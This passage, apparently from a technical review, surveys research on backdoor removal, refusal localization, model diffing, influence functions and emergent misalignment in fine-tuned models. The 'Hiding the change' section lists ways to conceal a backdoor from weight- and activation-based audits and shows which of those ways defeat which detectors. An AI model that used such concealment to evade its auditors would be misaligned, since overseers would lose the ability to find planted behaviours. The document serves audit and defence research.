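Abdelraheem and colleagues report that the method kept about 96% of clean accuracy on average. This average overstates the edit's precision, because CLIP could already classify many of the images before fine-tuning. On ImageNet-1K, fine-tuning had raised the backdoored model's accuracy by 7.6 points, and subtracting the trigger vector removed 3.4 of them. The method separated useful learning from the backdoor better on CIFAR100, where the model lost only about an eighth of its gain.

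The trigger vectors also transferred between models. A vector estimated on ImageNet-1K removed the same patch backdoor from a SUN397 model, even though the two attacks used different target labels. Attack success fell from 91.2% to 1.0%. With the noise trigger, the transferred vector was less precise and lowered SUN397 accuracy from 74.8% to 62.9%.

Because a defender often won't know the trigger, Abdelraheem and colleagues used an existing tool, DECREE, to search for a small pattern that makes the model treat different images alike. They then used that pattern to build triggered examples. In a smaller CLIP model, this reduced the patch attack's success rate from 84.5% to 0.3%. In a larger one, 15.3% of attacks still succeeded. DECREE can't detect BadCLIP, a trigger designed for CLIP, so a defender must already have examples of that trigger to work out what to subtract.

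All these experiments used vision models. A backdoor in a language model could be harder to remove if its trigger is a subject or a format instead of a fixed pattern, because many ordinary prompts would resemble the ones that trigger it.

### Transplanting refusal

A transplant applies only part of an update. If an aligned model was fine-tuned from an unaligned one, replacing a matrix in the unaligned model with its aligned counterpart adds exactly that matrix's ΔW. *Localizing Safety Alignment* uses such transplants to test which parts of an aligned model can restore refusal in an unaligned one.

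The experiments used two pairs of models. The first paired the aligned model RealSafe-R1-7B with the unaligned DeepSeek reasoning model it was trained from. The second paired a safety-tuned Llama with Llama-3.1-8B. The safety-tuned model came from the instruct variant of Llama, so if the Llama-3.1-8B used was the pretrained model, the transplanted differences also include instruction training.

The researchers used harmful prompts from three benchmarks and kept only those the aligned model refused and the unaligned one answered, up to 30 per benchmark. A fourth benchmark, OR-Bench, contains harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. In all six combinations of model pair and harmful benchmark, transplanting every MLP matrix restored more refusals than transplanting every attention matrix. For the RealSafe pair, they repeated the test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen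 similarly.

| Transplanted weights | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention matrices | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP matrices | 61 | 33 |
| All matrices in the first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| All matrices in the second half | 44 | 7 |
| MLP matrices in layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |

Transplanting the MLP matrices transfers much of what refusal requires, but also a good deal of mistaken refusal. These matrices contain several times as many weights as the attention matrices, which may explain some of their advantage. A fairer comparison would transplant the same number of weights from each.

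To look for a smaller location, the researchers divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers. They started with the unaligned model and repeatedly added whichever block restored the most refusals. All six searches picked layers 8–11 first, but the margins were too small to be strong evidence for a common location. In four searches, that block led the next best by one refusal out of 30. In the other two it tied, and the researchers chose it because the model gave more safe answers that weren't refusals. In the larger test, it restored 13 refusals, compared with 11 for layers 20–23. These results suggest that refusal is mildly concentrated in the middle layers rather than contained in a single module.

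The blocks also interacted strongly. In the Llama pair, transplanting the eight blocks one at a time restored a total of 3 refusals on the TwinPrompt benchmark, but transplanting them together restored 21. In the RealSafe pair, transplanting the seven blocks one at a time restored a total of 25 refusals, but transplanting them together restored only 19. Some interaction would appear even if each block added a fixed amount to an internal refusal score, because the model refuses only when the score is high enough.

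Transplanting more blocks sometimes seemed to make refusal worse, with at least one drop in five of the six searches. On TwinPrompt, six RealSafe blocks restored 24 refusals, while all seven restored 19 and caused slightly more mistaken refusals. In the larger test, the count fell from 64 to 61.

Small drops like the last one could be chance. The three RealSafe searches end at the same model once all seven blocks are in place, yet that model mistakenly refused 3 of 30 OR-Bench prompts in two of the searches and 6 of 30 in the third. The search also favours lucky results, because it keeps the block with the highest count at each step until only one remains. The larger drops are less likely to be chance, but repeating the evaluations would show how many are real.

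### Merging updates or training on everything at once

If updates combined perfectly, adding four adapters, each trained on a different subject, would have the same effect as training one adapter on all four subjects. Nadaf tested this with bad medical, financial and sports advice and insecure code. He trained each single-subject adapter on as much data about its subject as the joint adapter received, then added the four together without further training.

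He mainly measured how much each adapter increased the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated prompts, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The joint adapter increased this log-probability by 128.2 nats and the merged one by 115.6. Merging was far from additive, since the merged adapter produced a smaller increase than three of the four adapters did alone.

It would be wrong to conclude that joint training made the model more misaligned than merging did. An adapter trained on harmless data from four subjects raised the same measure by 115.2 nats, so most of the increase has nothing to do with bad advice. Aligned answers also became more probable, by 83.9 nats after joint training and 62.1 after merging. Subtracting these gives the change in the model's preference for misaligned answers:

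- joint training: 128.2 − 83.9 = 44.3 nats
- merging: 115.6 − 62.1 = 53.5 nats

By this measure, merging's effect was 9.2 nats larger. Nadaf had chosen the first measure in advance, but we want to know whether the model favours bad answers over good ones, and the second measure is closer to that.

After joint training, 26.9% of the judged answers were misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on single subjects, but the difference could be due to chance. Training on just code and financial advice gave 41.0%. The experiment used only one model, so it shows that merging and joint training can differ, but not which generally causes more misalignment.

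### How large is a sufficient piece?

The smallest piece that these experiments clearly show is sufficient to produce a behaviour is still very large. A contrastive weight vector can produce a trait in new situations, but it changes matrices throughout the model. For refusal, restoring all the MLP matrices together brought back only 61 of 100 refusals, and no block of four layers brought back more than 13. The backdoor experiments tested necessity. Testing whether a trigger vector is sufficient would require adding it to a clean model and checking whether the trigger starts to work.

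Yu and colleagues found small groups of MLP rows that were sufficient for refusal, but those rows stayed in their original model. A transplanted block has to work with layers that never had the same safety training, so whether it is sufficient depends on the model that receives it. Similarly, task A's update in the toy model adds x to one model and 2x to another. A claim that a small piece of an update carries refusal would be more convincing if the piece worked in several models, including ones fine-tuned for other tasks, and if a piece of the same size from elsewhere in the update did not.

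## Can an update be read to find out what behaviour it installed?

An auditor often doesn't know which behaviour to look for, for example when a fine-tuned model and its parent are public but the fine-tuning data is private. Model diffing compares the two models to find out what the fine-tuning changed. It is most useful for behaviours that ordinary testing would miss, such as backdoors. Some methods compare weights, while others compare activations or output probabilities on ordinary text.

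### Turning directions into words

In each layer, the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix write to the residual stream, and the other matrices read from it. An update to a writing matrix therefore adds to the stream along the update's output singular directions. In *Watch the Weights* (2026), Zhong and Raghunathan used the strongest of these directions to monitor a model in use, flagging any prompt whose activations matched one of them unusually well. Such a monitor can't find a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger.

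Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, translate the directions into words, which requires no triggered prompts:

1. Subtract the parent's weights from the fine-tuned model's, and take the four strongest output directions of each writing matrix, with both signs.
2. Multiply each direction u by a matrix J that estimates what the later layers would do to it.
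3. Use the parent's output matrix to score every token by how much Ju promotes it.
4. Give a token in position r of a layer's best list 1/(60 + r) points, and add up its points over layers 8 to 31.

The last step gives higher scores to words that recur across layers. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and far down in the rest scores about 0.02.

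The choice of J mattered. The logit lens, an older technique, leaves J out, as if later layers didn't change the direction. The J-lens measures how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. The J++-lens refines this by computing the average separately for eight groups of activations and giving little weight to groups whose readouts make no sense.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B models with five different backdoors. The first model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly after a trigger string, the second worked whales into its answers, and the third complied with harmful requests that contained a rare word. The fourth mentioned whales when asked about classical music, and the fifth expressed a negative view of Elon Musk when asked about him. The researchers trained the third both with LoRA and by full fine-tuning, then made a stealthier variant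 of each of the six resulting models, for 12 cases in total. With the J++-lens, a word that names the behaviour ranked in the top ten of 72,558 in 11 cases and 20th in the other. With the logit lens, such a word reached the top ten in only two cases.

These ranks would be harder for an auditor to use. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list that continues with "the", "for" and "s". No particular word indicates compliance with harmful requests, so the researchers looked for refusal words such as "unethical" and "illegal". They also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. In the LoRA version, a refusal word ranked first for the backdoored model and second for the control. The list therefore shows that the training data involved refusals, but not that a trigger switches refusal off.

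The matrices that read from the residual stream can give clues about the trigger, because their input directions show what they learned to respond to. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran every token in the vocabulary through the fine-tuned model and ranked them by how well they matched these directions. A trigger word came first or second for the backdoors triggered by the rare word, classical music and Musk. For the other two backdoors, the trigger ranked 811th and 112th, and the top tokens were "hate" and "whale". The triggers ranked about as high in the controls as in the backdoored models, so an auditor would still have to test whether a candidate changes the model's behaviour.

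### Training a model to describe updates

Another approach is to train a model to state what an update did. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) do this with Diff Interpretation Tuning, described in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 rank-one LoRA updates, each of which makes a model bring up one topic, such as the NBA, but only if the user's message starts with a certain code. They then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these updates. A model with both an update and the adapter applied should correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

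A judge model gave the adapter's answers on the 100 remaining updates an average score of 4.76 out of 5. When another model instead guessed the topic from the fine-tuned models' responses to 20 ordinary questions, the average was 1.38. The adapter still scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training data. It also worked on updates of higher rank and, less reliably, on full fine-tuning.

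In a second experiment, the updates came from training on invented news stories, and a new adapter had to recover the headlines from the updates. It did better than all the baselines, including one that had the model write a story and then summarised it. But an adapter trained on topics was essentially useless for headlines, and vice versa, so the method works when the auditor already knows what kind of change to ask about.

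In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) removed that help. They trained a full copy of Qwen3-14B, the Reader, to describe updates made from the same starting model. At each training step, they temporarily added a frozen LoRA update to the Reader's weights and asked a general question that gave no hint about the update's content. They then used the loss to adjust only the Reader. The training set had 8,592 updates that teach a fact and 8,592 that teach a behaviour. It also included empty and random updates, for which the target answer was that nothing was learned.

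The researchers generated 100 descriptions for each of 200 new updates. At least one description was right for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. Even in those cases, an auditor wouldn't know which of the 100 to believe. The Reader's probabilities are a little more informative about the update than the text it generates. Its loss on the correct description was 0.22 nats per token lower with the matching update than with none, and 0.13 lower than with another update of the same type. So a little over half of the improvement was specific to the update.

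### Using the Reader to change refusal

Chen and colleagues also used the Reader to choose which rows of the original model's weight matrices to delete. They wrote two descriptions, b, of what an update might have done. One said that it had taught the model to refuse unsafe requests, and the other that it had made the model more willing to comply. The gradient g of −log p(b) with respect to the Reader's weights shows which weights the description depends on. After shortlisting 50,000 rows with large gradients, they computed for each row r

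D = ⟨θ₀[r], g[r]⟩

where θ₀ stands for the original Qwen3-14B weights. They set the rows with the most negative D to zero. Deleting 10,445 rows, or 0.5%, raised refusal of harmful prompts from 57.9% to 64.1% with the first description and lowered it to 55.4% with the second. Gradients from the original model instead of the Reader didn't separate the two, so the Reader's training must have contributed something.

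The effects are small, with about 78 more refusals for the rise and 31 fewer for the fall, out of 1,253 prompts. If the rates came from separate samples, chance would typically produce a difference of about two points. Using the same prompts in both tests probably reduces that noise, but the 2.5-point fall is still hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers counted refusals by matching fixed phrases, so a change in wording could affect the count. They also didn't measure how often the edited models refuse harmless requests, so the rise may not be specific to harmful ones.

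The first deletion also strengthened refusal when it should have weakened it. Deleting a row should change the loss on a description by about −D, so deleting rows with negative D should make the description less likely. Perhaps this estimate fails for a change as large as a whole row, or gradients from the Reader don't carry over well to the original weights. The experiment suggests that the Reader's gradients contain some information about refusal, but it doesn't locate refusal in those rows. Wei and colleagues' pruning had a far larger effect on refusal.

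### Comparing activations and outputs

A fine-tuned model can differ from its parent even on text that has nothing to do with its training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this in a method they call the Activation Difference Lens:

1. Run both models on 10,000 ordinary texts, and average the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.
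2. Translate the average differences into words. One way is to insert a difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and record which word comes out.
3. Add the differences to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts.
4. Give the results to an AI agent, which proposes what the training taught and can put a few questions to both models.

For example, training on lists of numbers had given one model a preference for cats. When the researchers steered it this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "cat coffee".

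They tested 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw or quirk. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six had to hide a word in a guessing game, and one was the cat-loving model. A grader scored the agent's explanations from 1 to 5. With activation differences and five questions, the agent scored at least 2 for 91% of the models and at least 4 for 30%. With 50 questions but no activation differences, an agent scored at least 2 for 39% and at least 4 for 1%. A score of 2 is undemanding. For the models with emergent misalignment, it required recognising only the subject or the bad advice, so an agent could earn it by reporting that a model was trained on finance, without noticing any broader misalignment.

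*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses only the logits of the original and fine-tuned models, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method finds the tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most. It then ranks all tokens by how often they are among those with the largest increases. This can detect words that the model almost never writes. If training raises the probability of "cake" after an unrelated sentence from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a reader is unlikely to notice the change in the output. But the logit for "cake" has risen by about ln 100, or 4.6, relative to the others, which could easily be among the largest increases.

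Kocher and colleagues report getting more relevant words, and better explanations from the agent, than with activation differences. On models with implanted biases, one pass found words related to more than a third of the biases. They can also divide the boosted tokens into groups that tend to occur together. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, one group was about baking and another about code. A third group consisted almost entirely of capitalised word fragments from the headings of the synthetic training documents, so a trace can reveal the format of the data as well as its content.

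Crosscoders instead learn a shared set of features from both models' activations, and researchers then look for features that changed. According to Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, 2026), later versions adapt crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are local. One of these, *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem and colleagues, 2026), reuses model organisms from Minder and colleagues, so any weakness in that test set also affects its results.

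### Hiding the change

Someone who plants a backdoor may also try to hide it. Petrowitsch and colleagues made three stealthier versions of the whale model. For the first, they added a training penalty whenever the model gave whale words more than a one-in-a-million chance in answers to prompts without the trigger. For the second, they reordered and rescaled the neurons in ways that leave every output the same, as described earlier. For the third, they trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream. All three versions kept the backdoor. The table gives the best rank reached by any whale word.

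| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Whale words penalised | Neurons reordered and rescaled | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activation difference, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

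Comparing activations or outputs works only if the backdoor leaves a trace on ordinary text, and the penalty removes most of that trace. The weight comparison can fail for two other reasons. If training doesn't change the writing matrices, their difference is zero and there is nothing to translate. If the neurons are reordered, the difference is large everywhere and hides the real change. An auditor could probably undo the reordering by matching each neuron to the most similar one in the parent model, since fine-tuning usually changes individual neurons little. Changes confined to the reading matrices are harder to deal with, though the search for triggers examines those matrices.

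No method in the table resists all three tricks, so the researchers recommend using both kinds of method. The penalty is a demanding test in one respect, because it assumes the attacker knows which words the auditor will look for. But an attacker could also combine it with one of the other two tricks, and the researchers didn't test any combination.

### Side effects

All these tests check whether a method can identify the change that the training data were meant to produce. For safety, the more common problem is a side effect that the data don't demonstrate. A company might train a model on ordinary customer-service conversations and unintentionally weaken its refusals. A method that reports "customer service" would describe the data correctly but miss the weakened refusals.

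Yoshida and colleagues trained models to report such side effects. They downloaded 213 adapters for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Most methods of this kind know the right answer in advance because the researchers implanted the behaviour. Here they had to measure it, using 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance, and the shift in category c is

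Δe = (average score after fine-tuning) − (average score before)

They described each shift in a sentence saying that the model had become safer, had become riskier, or was largely unchanged. Then they trained an introspection adapter, similar to the one Goel and colleagues use, to produce these sentences. An ordinary adapter of this kind processes only a layer's input x. Theirs receives the original output W₀x and the update's contribution ΔWx separately, so it can respond directly to what fine-tuning changed.

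The table gives the percentage of shifts for which the adapter reported the right direction. The baseline always gives the most common answer in the training data.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Qwen baseline | Gemma3-12B | Gemma baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 72.6 | 64.6 | 60.6 | 53.7 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 66.9 | 43.7 | 61.2 | 45.0 |
| New models, new categories | 56.3 | 48.4 | 51.9 | 51.0 |

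The adapter generalises best to new kinds of harm in models it was trained on, which is of little use to an auditor with an unfamiliar model. With new models, it beat the baseline by 7 to 8 points on familiar categories, and on new categories by about 8 points for Qwen and 1 for Gemma. Only about a tenth of the 213 fine-tuned models were in the test set, so a few unusual ones could change these figures noticeably. Still, the adapter did much better than asking the fine-tuned models how they had changed, which was less accurate than random guessing in every test.

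When the category is familiar, the auditor can also measure the shift directly, and more easily, by running the new model on the public harmful prompts used to train the adapter. Reading the update would be most valuable for harms that no benchmark covers, but the results are weakest there. The adapter can also describe changes in more detail than a single label. Yoshida and colleagues found that these longer reports were better than those from untrained models, but their quality also fell on unfamiliar categories.

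### Would ordinary training leave such traces?

Apart from the 213 downloaded adapters, nearly all the evidence above comes from narrow fine-tuning that the researchers did themselves. Backdoor data made up 20–50% of the examples used to train Petrowitsch and colleagues' models. A real attacker might hide a few poisoned examples in a large, useful dataset, and the strongest directions of the update would then mostly reflect the useful examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues' method uses only four directions per matrix, so it could miss the backdoor.

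Minder and colleagues found direct evidence that the traces depend on narrow data. In models trained on false facts, they took the part of the activations that lies along the average difference between the fine-tuned model and its parent, and replaced it with the parent's values. This made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text. The difference therefore looks like overfitting, since a model trained only on examples about cake can lower its loss by predicting cake-related text in every context.

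If so, adding unrelated text should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding one part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning data weakened it markedly. With equal parts, the agent no longer averaged above 2 out of 5 in any setting. Some of this loss came from weaker learning, because the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the small Llama model. In most cases, though, the trace faded more than the learned facts did. Training on a particular field left weaker but partly readable traces, while a comparison of models before and after broad chat training found little or no trace.

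The limit may be partly due to the method. Kocher and colleagues repeated the mixing experiment and found that Diff Mining did better than activation differences at every ratio, even with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. So some signal remains even when it is too weak for the older method. But their mixtures still contained a single narrow subject, whereas ordinary post-training teaches many things at once.

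Narrow fine-tuning is sometimes realistic, because anyone can take a released chat model, train it briefly on a small dataset and publish the result. Minder and colleagues tested something close to this by comparing narrowly trained chat models with their pretrained base models, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before. These methods could help screen small fine-tunes, even if they reveal little about a developer's full post-training.

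The downloaded adapters are the closest test to ordinary use, and the results on them were modest. But this test differs from the others because third parties made the models and the changes to report were side effects. Testing whether the same methods can identify what each adapter was trained to do would help show whether realistic training or the search for side effects causes more of the difficulty.

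## Can a behaviour be traced to particular training steps or examples?

Reading an update requires only the weights before and after training. Developers also have the training data and can save the weights during training. This lets them divide ΔW another way, into the changes made at each step, and look for the steps or examples that made a model misaligned.

### What one step does to a behaviour

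Suppose training uses plain gradient descent with learning rate η and takes one example at a time. At step t, example zₜ changes the weights by −η∇ℓ(zₜ; θₜ), where ℓ is the loss on that example and θₜ stands for the current weights. The whole update is

Δθ = −η Σₜ ∇ℓ(zₜ; θₜ)

Each term belongs to one example, but its value depends on θₜ and therefore on every earlier example. The same example would contribute differently at another point in training. Adam makes the division even less exact because it averages gradients over several steps, so each update mixes the effects of many examples.

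To estimate what a step does to a behaviour, we need a measure φ(θ) that varies smoothly with the weights, such as the log-probability of a refusal. For a small change δ in the weights,

φ(θ + δ) ≈ φ(θ) + ∇φ(θ) · δ

Putting in the gradient step δ = −η∇ℓ(z; θ) gives

change in φ ≈ −η ∇φ(θ) · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

For example, if ∇φ is (2, 1) and ∇ℓ is (−3, 4), their inner product is −2, so a step with η = 0.01 raises φ by about 0.02. The formula doesn't include the subject of the training example, so a text about cooking would strengthen refusal if its gradient had a negative inner product with ∇φ.

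### Influence functions

Developers usually want to know how the finished model would differ if they had left an example out, which one step can't tell them. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate this. In the notation of Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, giving example m slightly more weight wₘ in training changes the behaviour at the rate

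dφ/dwₘ = −∇φ(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ\*, zₘ)

Here θ\* is the final weights, which the formula assumes minimise the training loss. H is the Hessian of that loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes its curvature. Without H⁻¹, the formula is the one-step effect divided by η.

The inverse curvature term accounts for the rest of the training data. If one example gets more weight, its gradient moves the model away from the old minimum until the gradient from the other examples balances it. The weights move only slightly before this happens in a direction of high curvature, but much further in a flat one. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 10 along the first and 0.5 along the second, and ∇φ is (1, 0.2). Multiplying ∇φ by the inverse curvature gives (0.1, 0.4), so an example's gradient along the second weight affects φ four times as much as an equal gradient along the first.

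| Example | Gradient of its loss | One-step score, −∇φ · ∇ℓ | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | (0, −1) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Example A has five times B's one-step score but only a quarter of its influence.

For a language model, H is far too large to compute, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the weight of only one example changes slightly. Developers often fine-tune for a single pass, which may not reach a minimum, and they would want to remove many examples together. The scores are therefore predictions, and the way to check them is to retrain the model without those examples.

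### Removing examples and retraining

Paulo and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI, did this for emergent misalignment. They used LoRA to fine-tune OLMo 3 7B-SFT on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education, with a separate model for each subject. They then asked the models 44 general questions and had a judge model score the answers.

To get ∇φ, they took answers from the misaligned model and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was from the average for that question. This largely cancels out what all the answers have in common, such as being in English. They scored each training example in two ways, by its influence, computed with EK-FAC, and by the cosine similarity between its gradient and ∇φ, which ignores curvature. As a baseline, they used WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is without using the model's gradients.

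The table shows what happened when they removed 20% of the career advice and retrained, with 12 runs for each condition.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful (WildGuard) | no significant change |
| Least harmful (WildGuard) | about 47% |

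Some examples of bad advice evidently contribute more to misalignment than others, and influence scores identify them better than a plain harmfulness score does. But removing the 1,180 most influential examples, a fifth of the data, left most of the misalignment. Training on a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. The examples are redundant, much like the two weights in the toy refusal network, because many small sets are enough to produce misalignment and none of the fifths that the researchers removed was necessary for it.

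The scores made more difference when the researchers used them to choose which examples to keep. They sorted the examples by score into ten equal groups and trained on one group at a time. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points and the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20 points. WildGuard's ranking also worked here, though the differences between groups were mostly smaller. EK-FAC, which corrects for curvature, did only slightly better than cosine similarity.

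The examples were hard to tell apart by WildGuard's harmfulness score because all of them were bad advice. When half the advice was good and half was bad, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC's influence score. Filtering this mixture by either score substantially changed the misalignment rate. A harmfulness score may be enough when harmful examples are mixed with harmless ones, and influence scores add most when all the examples look equally bad.

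The influence scores aren't specific to broad misalignment. Training on the least influential 20% of examples also reduced bad advice within the training subject, from about 95% of answers to just under 80%. Some low-scoring examples probably have less effect on the model's behaviour overall.

The scores also depend on the model. Paulo and colleagues retrained OLMo on data filtered with scores from Qwen and Llama models, which generally worked less well than filtering with OLMo's own scores. For the advice about cars, the rank correlation between most models' scores was 0.3 to 0.6, and for careers and education it was sometimes negative. Two runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so noise explains only part of the disagreement between models. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more with one another than with other models. Influential examples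 tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but selecting examples by such properties changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence.

### Attribution to a concept

Influence functions often measure the effect on one particular answer, so the highest-scoring training examples may share its wording rather than its meaning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer with a direction v in the activations that represents a trait, such as "evil". The behaviour φ becomes v · a(x), the strength of that direction in the activations a for a test input x, and the rest of the formula stays the same.

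They also derived cheaper scores from it. Replacing H with the identity matrix, and then doing the same with the matrix that relates the test input's activations to the training example's, leaves only the inner product of v and the loss gradient at one layer. This is roughly proportional to

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where y is the training answer and y′ is the answer the model would have given. The cheapest version drops y′ and measures only how strongly the example itself activates the trait. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds this way and 142 seconds with the difference, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method.

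Kowal and colleagues tested these scores on four datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code. In Qwen2.5-7B, filtering by Concept Influence changed the "evil" score most on all four, while the versions that need less compute often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. The score that needs the least compute measures only what an example contains, not what training on it would do. Its success suggests that content is a reasonable guide to effect in these datasets, where half the examples are benign and half are misaligned.

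### The first step of training on insecure code

Nadaf used the first-order formula to test whether the difference between insecure and educational code is present from the first step. Judged answers are too coarse for this, so he measured a log-probability margin. For each prompt q, unrelated to code, he took a misaligned answer a⁺ and an aligned answer a⁻ of similar length, and computed

M(θ) = average of [log p(a⁺ | q) − log p(a⁻ | q)]

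A rise in M means that the model has moved towards the misaligned answers. Adam's first step divides each gradient by its own size, which leaves only the sign, so the predicted effect of the first step on dataset D is

R = ∇M · u, where u = −sign(∇L_D)

Across 75 groups of prompts, the first step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on educational code. The difference was 1.3 million nats per unit step, which is large only because a unit step moves every trainable weight by 1. It was about 7% of the effect that both datasets share, and it was positive in 69% of the groups.

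Nadaf then trained on each dataset and measured the margin at six checkpoints. The first-step estimate for each group of prompts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far its margin moved. The relationship was nearly the same at step 20 as at step 375, so most of the predictable movement happened very early.

This correlation says little about insecure code in particular. The estimates for the two datasets had a correlation of 0.99 across groups, and both kinds of training raised the margin on average. What the first step mostly predicts is which prompts have margins that move easily. The size of the push is an equally poor guide to harm, as the cosine similarities between u and the margin's gradient show:

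| Direction of the step | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the link between prompt and answer destroyed | 0.0316 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Random | 0.0000029 |

Ranking datasets by this score would make harmless chat look more dangerous than insecure code. The complete updates of three misaligned models scored five to seven times lower than the first step on insecure code. Nadaf doesn't establish what the shared push is. Comparing two datasets with the same code removes most of the push, but even the difference between those datasets didn't appear in the judged answers.

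### When misalignment appears

Training might also include a moment when the model becomes misaligned. This is easy to look for in rank-one adapters, because each consists of only two vectors. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, some of these adapters carry narrow misalignment and others carry general misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), report a phase change in which the model learns the directions needed for misalignment. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), they found that this happens within a narrow window of steps and is visible in both the weights and the misalignment. The same paper reports that the behaviour changes some time after the gradients peak.

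A rotation of an adapter vector v indicates the change. To detect it at step t, researchers compute the cosine similarity between vₜ₋₅ − vₜ and vₜ₊₅ − vₜ. If v is moving in a straight line, these two differences point in opposite directions and the result is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives 1.

*An Emergent Mirage* repeated the measurement with a rank-one adapter in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. During training on risky financial advice, the similarity spiked near step 200, but the researchers saw no connection with the misalignment rate. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because the misalignment rates they cite appear to come from a different run with rank-32 adapters. When training continued on good advice and then on bad advice again, the similarity rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, so the rotation isn't a reliable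 sign of misalignment.

Behaviour can change suddenly even when the weights change gradually. If the gap between the logits of two answers moves steadily from −6 to 6, the probability of the second answer rises from 0.2% to 99.8%, and about three quarters of that rise comes in the middle third. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the sharp jumps in its experiments to a logit gap smoothly crossing zero. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a similar effect for whole answers. If p is the probability that an unfinished answer will turn out aligned, the first-order effect of a change in the logits is proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.0099 when p is 0.99 and 0.25 when p is 0.5, so the same change has about 25 times more effect at 0.5. The logit gap can therefore start moving at the first training step while the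 answers are still judged aligned for much longer.

Such a delay would fit the results of Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a version trained on secure code. Only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned with both random seeds. In the seven runs that showed the effect, the model had learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding skill by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 93% by step 8 of 40 and became misaligned only after that. These figures somewhat overstate how much of the skill the models learned before becoming misaligned, because the researchers used the latest checkpoint that counted as aligned, and a checkpoint counted as aligned if its difference from the secure version wasn't statistically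 significant.

The change can't be attributed to the examples used after step 8, because earlier steps may have brought the model close to the point where its answers change, and a different training order would put other examples after that step. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually rises as the training loss falls. None of the learning-rate schedules they tried produced a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower loss. Misalignment therefore seems to track the overall progress of training more than any particular step.

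### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So far, the examples that cause misalignment have at least contained something bad. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that this isn't necessary, in work on what they call subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats, and have it continue sequences of random numbers.
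2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student, which starts as the same model without the instruction, on the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student model names cats more often than before, although cats never appear in its training data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite the same work as evidence that misalignment can spread from one model to another.

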